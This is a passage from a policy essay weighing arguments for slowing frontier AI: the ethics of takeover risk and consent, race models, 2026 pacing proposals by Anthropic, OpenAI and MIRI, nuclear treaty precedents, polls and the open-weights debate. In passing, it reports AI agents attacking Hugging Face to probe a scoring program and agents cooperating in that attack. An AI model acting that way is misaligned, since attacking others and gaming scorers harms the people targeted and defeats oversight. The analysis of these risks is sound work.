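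The challengers agree that an AI takeover would be terrible for the people it killed. But if those deaths are the main loss, they must again be weighed against the deaths that earlier cures would prevent, and speed looks much better. The challengers suspect that people favour delay out of attachment to the human species as a category, which is not a utilitarian reason. They admit that AIs might have less valuable lives than people, or lives not worth living, but they say that nobody has good evidence either way and that the right response is to suspend judgement.

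Suspending judgement is difficult when the stakes are this large. Let *a* be the average value of an AI-run future as a share of the value of a human-run one. Cutting the risk of a takeover by one percentage point is worth (1 − *a*) × 10 million years of delay. If *a* is 50 per cent, that is 5 million years, and if *a* is 99 per cent, it is still 100,000. The interests of existing people decide the matter only if *a* is almost exactly 100 per cent. If *a* is higher than that, a total utilitarian would have to regard the takeover as an improvement. Anyone who does this calculation has to choose a value for *a*, and even a small departure from 100 per cent, in either direction, outweighs every other consideration. This sensitivity is a problem for the challengers, but it is also a reason not to base policy on the calculation.

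Ord's formulas don't settle the dispute. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a discussion of his framework, he explains that his curves aren't meant to measure all the value in the universe.

### Would AI successors have lives worth living?

AIs may have no experiences, in which case a galaxy full of machines would contain no happiness. Functionalists, who think that consciousness depends on how a system processes information and not on what it is made of, can't easily rule out experiences in AIs. Nor can anyone who relies on Bostrom's figure of 10²⁹ lives a second, because all those lives would be minds running on computers. But doubt about whether AIs have experiences is enough to restore most of the case for delay. If there is an even chance that AIs feel nothing, and their future would otherwise be as good as a human one, *a* is 50 per cent.

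A conscious AI could also devote itself to something worthless. Critics of the challenge point out that parents and children share genes and culture, so each generation inherits much of what the last one valued. The challengers answer that real AIs won't have random aims, because they learn from human writing and human training. That is true, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also learned from human writing, and seem to have acted mainly to find out how a scoring program worked. A civilisation with aims like that might contain very little happiness.

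*Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, records one speaker's more hopeful claim that AIs might value the distant future more than people do. Evolution gave people a tendency to discount future generations, but design or selection might produce AIs that maximise their long-term descendants. However, an AI that wants many descendants may not want them to be happy, and it could fill the future with miserable ones.

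The challengers also compare a takeover to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next, since everyone now alive will die anyway. But children don't usually kill their parents to take their place, and parents help shape their successors. Some critics add that people inherit obligations as well as property, and have no right to trade away their descendants' influence. This argument appeals to loyalty more than to totals, which partly confirms what the challengers suspected, though loyalty may still be a good reason.

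If AIs can have good lives, they can also have bad ones. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) argues that developers would have responsibilities towards the systems they create, and that the debate over AGI has neglected these. A company in a hurry could make millions of copies of a system before anyone knew how to tell whether it was suffering. AI welfare can therefore be a reason to go slowly.

### Who agreed to the risk?

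Adding up benefits leaves out whether people agreed to the gamble. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it opens to let a ship through. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing the passenger and two close family members. Any sensible passenger would refuse. The example is one-sided, because five minutes are worth almost nothing, and a family with a dying relative in the car might tell the driver to go. But the decision would still be the family's, because the driver asked first.

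The blogger Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that people constantly put others at risk without asking. They might run somebody over on the way to work or give a friend the flu. He is right that banning all such risks would make ordinary life impossible. But drivers impose small risks on one another under laws that voters can change, and nearly everyone benefits from being able to travel. A company that launched an AGI with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone would impose a far larger risk on billions of people who had no say.

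*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* puts the burden on the people who want to build AGI to show that the risks are manageable, but doesn't call for a ban. The 2025 statement against building superintelligence went further by demanding strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but they are a very small part of the population that would share the risk.

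The objection from consent would be much weaker if an informed majority accepted the gamble. But future generations can't vote, and present voters may care little about them, so a majority could consent to a launch that total utilitarians would strongly oppose.

### Who gains and who bears the risk?

People with no share in an AGI's gains would face the same danger as its owners. Someone who harms others can normally compensate them afterwards, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Any promise to share the gains would therefore have to be binding before the launch.

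Delay can also be unfair, because people who are dying now would bear the burden of waiting while, on the total view, nearly all the benefit would go to people who don't exist yet. A total utilitarian would accept this if delay increased total welfare, but someone who cares how burdens are distributed might accept it only if governments did much more for dying patients in the meantime, for example by funding narrower medical AI.

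### Is a lasting unjust order as bad as extinction?

Under Ord's formulas, a change that made every future year 10 per cent less valuable would lose roughly as much value as a 10 per cent chance of extinction. He suggests that an outcome can count as an existential catastrophe only if about a tenth or less of the future's value remains. An oligarchy that permanently halved the future's value would not qualify, but it would still be half as bad as extinction.

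This weakens the earlier case that lock-in could be the greater danger. If lock-in is half as bad as extinction and the risk of AI escaping control is 5 per cent, the chance of lock-in has to exceed 10.5 per cent, twice the earlier threshold.

How bad a permanent oligarchy would be depends on what makes a life go well. Someone who counts only happiness might find little wrong with it if its subjects were comfortable. Ord's framework can treat inequality as bad in itself, but it leaves out freedoms and moral rules that don't depend on value. Someone who puts freedom first may think that a permanent oligarchy wrongs its subjects even if they are content.

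Many people also doubt that extinction harms anyone who would otherwise have lived, since those people would never exist. But a lasting tyranny would have victims in every generation. A strict person-affecting view gives even those victims little weight because, as Bostrom notes, different decisions today would lead to different people being born. Still, few people would say that the subjects of a tyranny have no complaint because they owe their existence to it.

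The table lists the direction in which each moral view pushes the pace of frontier development, and a factual belief that would reverse it.

| Moral view | Push on pace | Belief that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| All future lives count equally, and an AI-run future would be much worse | Slower | Waiting raises the total risk of extinction |
| The same, but an AI-run future would be just as good | Faster, for the sake of people alive now | AIs would feel nothing or pursue worthless aims |
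| Future lives count, but 3% less each year | Faster | A year's delay cuts the risk by more than about 3 percentage points |
| Only existing people count | Faster | A year's delay cuts the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points |
| The worst off come first | Faster | Most of them would get none of the benefits |
| Nobody may risk everyone's life without consent | Slower | An informed majority accepts the risk |
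| Those who bear the risk must share the gains | Slower | Binding arrangements already guarantee them a share |
| Preventing permanent domination comes first | Slower, if racing puts AGI in few hands | A slowdown would entrench the leading companies |

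## Who could set the pace, and whom would a slowdown leave behind?

Slowing AI development depends on the developers, and each of them fears being the only one to slow down. Several researchers have built simple models of the resulting race. Most of the models suggest that the race would be safer with fewer developers, but that could also concentrate power.

### Why does nobody want to slow down alone?

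The employees who signed the July letter on pacing said no laboratory could step back by itself because of "intense competitive pressure." Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the race would be a prisoner's dilemma only if developers thought the danger was small. In its model, two developers each choose whether to build superintelligence. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's AI matters. Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 10 to a developer, losing to a rival is worth −10, and an AI disaster is worth −90 to both. The table shows what one developer can expect on average.

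| What the two developers do | 5% risk of disaster | 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and its rival waits | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| It waits and its rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At a 5 per cent risk, the developer should build whether or not its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if the rival waits, and −4.5 instead of −14 if the rival builds. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and get −4.5 each, when they could have had 0 by both waiting.

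At a 20 per cent risk of disaster, a developer does better if both wait than if it builds alone, but it would still rather build than let its rival build unopposed. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by cooperating and otherwise each chase a rabbit. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 10 per cent. That threshold is the value of winning divided by the sum of the value of winning and the loss from disaster.

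In a stag hunt, an agreement to wait can hold without punishment if each side trusts the other to keep it. At a 20 per cent risk, a developer should wait if it sees at least a 44 per cent chance that its rival will wait too. At a 12 per cent risk, it would need to be about 81 per cent sure.

Developers' decisions about pace depend on how much risk they believe there is. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, while Zuckerberg expects the market to keep AI safe. Executives who disagree this much may judge the payoffs of racing differently. States can misjudge the race too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race, so it gains less than it expected.

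### Are more developers more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

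Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

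*s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety. As more teams join, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by reducing safety.

The next table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas with μ = 2. At this value, the full range of skill matters twice as much as the full range of precautions.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
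|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the danger in every row, and reducing enmity lowers it or leaves it at zero. However, adding teams does not raise the danger when teams know only their own skill and skill matters far more than precautions, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

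The model leaves a lot out. In it, teams choose their level of safety once, and precautions only slow them down, whereas a real company might win customers by being reliable. The model is better at explaining why companies are tempted to cut corners than at predicting how many will.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Firms can expect to gain from AGI if the market is below a critical size, but in a larger market they race even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

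*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region", where rivals rush to deploy AGI despite an expected loss. It gives the leader a slim chance of survival and the follower none. That seems too strong for most commercial races, where the company that finishes second may lose a great deal of money but its staff will usually survive.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources always bring AGI sooner. They also make it more dangerous when many firms are competing, but can make it safer when there are few, because some of the money goes into precautions. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a race between two or three companies.

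According to the model, a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly should also lead its rivals to slow down. Events in autumn 2026 don't clearly support this. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan site. However, Google may have trained those models before the pause, and a temporary pause is a weak commitment.

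The models also give different results on openness. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know one another's skill. But developers in a stag hunt need to know that their rivals are waiting. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. A developer could be tempted to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but reassured by proof that the rival is taking precautions. Inspectors should therefore report on precautions as well as capability.

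Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation sometimes helps. Neither model includes the risk of a coup by an AI project's leaders, which could make a merger dangerous in itself.

### What did the companies and their staff propose in 2026?

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. It also suggested that an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could inspect the most powerful projects.

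The employees' letter of July 2026 asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The letter did not specify a speed or a date. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

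In September, Amodei proposed three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check safety practices, report incidents and help to assess models during training as well as afterwards.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
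3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz praises both companies for this but says evaluators haven't received the full access the promise implied, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

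On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
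- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no specific thresholds.

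The waiting period is the most original part. If a company produced a much better model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep each new model out of capability research for a third to a half of that time, while older models kept helping. If new models came every three months, a 90-day wait would stop any model from helping to improve its immediate successor. The rule would therefore restrict companies more as progress sped up, which fits Amodei's comparison with the control rods in a nuclear reactor. The exemption for safety work could weaken the rule, because safety research can also make models more capable.

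Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait, about 8 per cent of the cycle in the six-month example. It also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to protect the weights better and improve alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Smaller research projects continue. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to follow.

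Amodei reasonably calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and Anthropic would need about nine such delays to gain one year.

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal in an OpenAI post a few hours after Amodei's. They call for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. They want limits even for perfectly aligned AI, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

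OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, admits the score is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants Congress to make the rules binding, while OpenAI's proposal relies on shared standards among developers.

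### How much further would a full halt go?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, possibly for decades. The treaty measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use:

- A run below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.
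- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- A run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit above which MIRI would forbid training. The regulatory framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would apply only above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That threshold is ten times MIRI's limit.

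The treaty would bar anyone from keeping computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. It would also ban some research, because better algorithms can make a small training run more powerful. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and its members could impose sanctions for violations and, if necessary, disrupt a forbidden project.

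The draft includes everyone on the grounds that partial pauses would be short. An American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes other drafts with different limits. One would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and two would let only an international laboratory train models above 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody knows which limit would be safe, and MIRI's researchers say they chose a low one because they fear setting it too high.

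### Who would be left behind?

MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing AI, so it would mostly restrict the means to build new systems. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, enough that a university anywhere would need approval to train a similar model from scratch. Countries with no frontier laboratory would lose the chance to create one. The United States would give up its lead and China its chance to overtake, but both would sit on the council from the start. The draft suggests offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining.

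Amodei's law would affect access differently. Companies below the frontier could keep advancing while the leaders slowed their training, which would help smaller developers catch up. But Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, and slower releases would leave the public further behind.

### Would China join a slowdown?

Beijing reacted to Amodei's September essay with hostility, dismissing the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interests. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, so it isn't surprising that Beijing took the calls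 for a slowdown as a rival's request for an advantage.

The United States has restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while "holding the line" on these controls. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also supports three chip-export bills and limits on China's use of data centres abroad. Chinese officials may see this as a request to slow down together while the United States continues to restrict China's access to computing power.

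Amodei's plan depends heavily on the controls. He estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An American slowdown that delayed progress by a year or two would use up that lead, unless China slowed as well or the controls lengthened it. Mowshowitz considers the lead more secure than Amodei does and thinks it leaves room for precautions. President Trump, who told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins," opposes slowing down because he wants the United States to stay ahead.

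The controls may gain time, but they make trust harder to build, and cooperation in a stag hunt depends on trust. The American government could offer to relax them in return for verifiable restraint, but would lose some of its advantage if China then broke the agreement. MIRI's treaty is meant to avoid this problem by tracking chips everywhere and placing both countries' large data centres under inspection.

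The two governments are still talking. In September they agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make cooperation on safety research much harder, so even a modest channel is worth protecting.

Chip controls can also hurt countries that have no part in this rivalry. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world but let 18 close allies buy freely. A country's access to the chips needed to build AI would have depended on its relations with the United States. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

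### Do the rules protect the companies that propose them?

Sacks argues that audit costs favour giant firms. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, adds that regulating laboratories that can afford "armies of lawyers" would let them write the rules and keep others out. He also complains that Amodei, who says a lot about aligning AI, says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

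The thresholds in Anthropic's June framework partly address the complaint about cost. The rules would apply only to developers that train models above 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A typical start-up would be exempt, but the cost of compliance could still deter a new rival that grew past the thresholds. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4 per cent of revenue at a company earning $500 million but only 0.04 per cent at a leading company earning $50 billion.

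Anthropic's finances give critics another reason to distrust it. The company joined the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock listing in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei's essay came less than two weeks later. UA.News also reports that a draft bill promoted by Anthropic leaked in October, and that one of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise it, including its treatment of state laws. In the essay, Amodei says that federal rules should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with the federal rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

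The listing doesn't prove that he is insincere. Shareholders might profit from rules that held rivals back, but they would lose from a delay that let Google move ahead. Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before the listing that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). In response to the charge of regulatory capture, the economist Alex Tabarrok says that real capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, while the argument over AI rules is public.

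According to Bueno de Mesquita, a company might also sincerely want regulation because common rules reduce the pressure on it to sacrifice safety. A company can want both safer competition and less of it, so its motives don't settle whether a rule is good. It is more useful to ask who writes the thresholds and whether a new company can afford to cross them. Le Pogam's question about the regulators also needs an answer, since an agency that can stop any training run could favour some firms or serve a government that wanted the best AI for itself.

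### How well did the nuclear bargain work?

One expert thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the closest precedent for asking most countries to give up a powerful technology, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows some of its principles.

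The treaty is a bargain between unequal parties. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them for the time being. All other members promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and could expect help with it, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming.

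Most countries without nuclear weapons kept their promise. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty in 1991. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty is also not the only reason so few countries have the bomb, since many relied on American or Soviet protection and had less need for one.

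The promise of peaceful access had mixed results. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and many more use nuclear medicine. But India built its first nuclear device, tested in 1974, with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by restricting sensitive technology, which made access harder for treaty members that had kept the rules. In 2008 the same exporters made an exception for India, allowing it to buy nuclear fuel and reactors even though it had never joined the treaty.

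The nuclear powers did worst on disarmament. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow reached separate agreements. None of the five has disarmed, and China is expanding its arsenal. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026. The promise to disarm had no deadline or inspectors, whereas inspectors could check whether the other countries were building weapons. After the members extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, the countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

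An AI treaty could repeat this pattern if poorer countries accepted binding limits while the leading countries only promised to share benefits and restrain themselves later. Countries without a frontier laboratory would do better to insist on deadlines for those promises, inspections of the leading countries, and access that begins the day they sign.

A country can also prosper without nuclear weapons, but one without advanced AI might fall behind in medicine, industry and defence, so it would be giving up more. Inspectors can keep track of uranium by weighing it, but they have no equivalent check for a model's weights, which a thief can copy. AI inspectors would have to rely on chips and data centres, which are easier to find.

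### How could a pause go wrong?

Bostrom, who favours a short pause just before deployment, warns that a badly implemented one could do more harm than good. If a pause came too early and nothing bad had happened by the end, voters might conclude that the danger was imaginary and refuse another pause when one was needed.

A pause could also stop only the careful developers, as Belrose feared, or a government might continue in secret under a national security exemption. A military project might then lead the field, with less outside scrutiny than Anthropic or OpenAI has today. Inspections reduce this danger, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that although verification slows the race during development, it makes the final stage less stable.

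A pause might also never end. MIRI's researchers admit that their treaty could create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think it would create fewer than the present course. An authority that can inspect every large data centre would be hard to abolish, and its officials might always find another reason to wait. It would be safer to publish the conditions for ending a pause and have independent judges decide whether developers had met them than to rely on a leader's opinion.

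### What does the public want, and who has had a say?

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll in which 63 per cent said so and 2 per cent said it was advancing too slowly. It also cites an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll in which 53 per cent considered it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday "destroy humanity".

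The wording of such polls matters. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", and 69 per cent said yes. But YouGov began the question by telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of profound risks to humanity, and gave no opposing argument. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64 per cent wanted no superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, but Pew, which does not, also found a large majority worried about speed.

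British opinion looks similar. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 adults for the campaign group ControlAI, 60 per cent favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. People in several Asian countries are much more enthusiastic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83 per cent of respondents in China and 80 per cent in Indonesia said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Online samples in China and Indonesia are more urban and educated than the population, and someone can like AI products and still want laboratories to slow down. The survey is therefore poor evidence of how fast people want AI to be developed, but it is a reason not to treat American opinion as the world's.

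The polls also rarely mention the downsides of waiting. A respondent who wants AI to slow down might change their mind if it meant that China would take the lead or that a parent would get treatment later. Others might want a longer pause if they learned that they would bear the risk and receive few of the benefits.

American companies and their employees have written most of the proposals for pacing so far. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't say how it would do so. Amodei's proposed law would go through Congress, which represents about 4 per cent of the world's population. MIRI's proposed treaty would begin with two governments, one of which holds no competitive national elections. Other countries would have the most influence before they joined, while the two powers still needed their signatures.

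## Can access be widened without adding to the danger?

Countries that accept limits on building AI will want something in return, and wider access is the obvious offer. But an AI that finds flaws in a bank's software can help people fix them or rob the bank. Restricting such a tool to a few organisations makes misuse less likely but gives those organisations power over everyone else. Releasing it to the public spreads both the power and the danger. Whether public release is worth the added danger depends largely on whether defenders with AI can stop attackers who also have it.

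### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments might ban physics or confiscate batteries, but the secret would leak and somebody would use it. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky in this respect.

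Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. He suggests that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, police can't reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, and no global body can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

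Verdon and other accelerationists think AGI will be safer if many people and companies have their own, because nobody could then dominate the rest and any system that attacked would face others at least as capable. They assume that defenders can notice an attack and respond before it does lasting damage. Bostrom's black ball is the opposite case, in which an attack takes few resources, is enormously destructive and is hard to stop in time.

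A calculation shows how good the defence would have to be. Suppose that one person in 100 million would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had one, and that each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. If a billion people have an AI that can supply the weapon, about ten will try, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. To reduce it to 1 per cent, defenders would have to stop 999 attempts in every 1,000. If only 10,000 people have the AI, the chance of a successful attack is about one in 100,000. But this leaves out what worries Verdon's side, which is what those 10,000 might do to everyone else with their monopoly.

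A defence against smaller harms can fail much more often and still be good enough. A bank that stops 90 per cent of attempted frauds is doing reasonably well, because each fraud that succeeds does limited damage. Verdon's argument is therefore more convincing for crimes like fraud than for engineered diseases.

Software is another fairly good case for wider access. Defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do, and can use AI to search them for flaws and watch for signs of attack. However, attackers need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with them all, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Between April and July 2026, organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own software, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s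 cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). But they had the models before most attackers had anything similar, so their success is good evidence that AI helps defenders who get it first and much weaker evidence that everyone can safely have it at once.

AIs from rival companies would also have to compete rather than cooperate. OpenAI's agents cooperated in the July attack on Hugging Face, though systems from different companies might be less likely to. But many products run on the same few models, which Kapoor and colleagues call a monoculture, so they could all fail in the same way.

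Bostrom's general remedy for black balls would require real-time surveillance of everyone and far stronger global governance, which a tyrant could use to stay in power permanently. For particular threats, he suggests narrower controls, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own synthesis machines. AI companies do something similar when they answer customers' requests without handing over a model's weights.

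### Should developers publish the weights?

Someone who has a model's weights doesn't depend on its developer. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt it to that language. Users can also decide what the model may say. Kapoor and colleagues list these benefits and add that open weights help scientific research, because closed models often have safety filters that block legitimate experiments, and companies retire old versions that other researchers need to repeat a result. Training Meta's Llama 2 models from scratch would have cost about $6 million at the cloud prices of early 2024, and anyone who downloaded them saved that money. However, publishing weights doesn't make the market for chips any less concentrated.

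Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, agree that open-source software has done far more good than harm, because openness has helped defenders more than attackers. They expect the reverse for very capable AI. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and train the model further in a dangerous skill. Attackers would also learn about exploits they couldn't easily have discovered otherwise. Finding a model's faults takes time and money, and repairs are rarely simple. The developer also can't make anyone install a corrected version, and people who want to exploit a fault have good reason to keep the old one.

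In 2023 they thought that existing models were arguably not yet capable of the most extreme harms, but that some later models would be too risky to publish, at least at first. Developers could release those models in stages and give researchers and auditors special access in the meantime. They might publish the weights once society's defences had improved.

Kapoor and colleagues replied that critics of openness often left out the comparison that matters. An open model that explains facts about a virus adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. What counts is the *marginal risk*, meaning the extra risk compared with closed models and existing tools such as web search. To measure it, they would ask six questions:

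1. What is the threat, and who would carry it out?
2. How great is the risk without open models?
3. What defences do people already have?
4. How much risk do open models add?
5. How easily could people defend themselves against the added risk?
6. What is uncertain, and what does the analysis assume?

They assessed seven studies of different kinds of misuse, and six left some of these questions wholly or partly unanswered. They judged the marginal risk low for tools that search software for flaws, because hackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. But they judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made the images far easier to produce and had already harmed victims.

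The test was not meant to settle every decision about release. It doesn't compare the risks of openness with its benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also set aside scenarios in which AI takes over, so someone who fears misalignment more than misuse would need other arguments.

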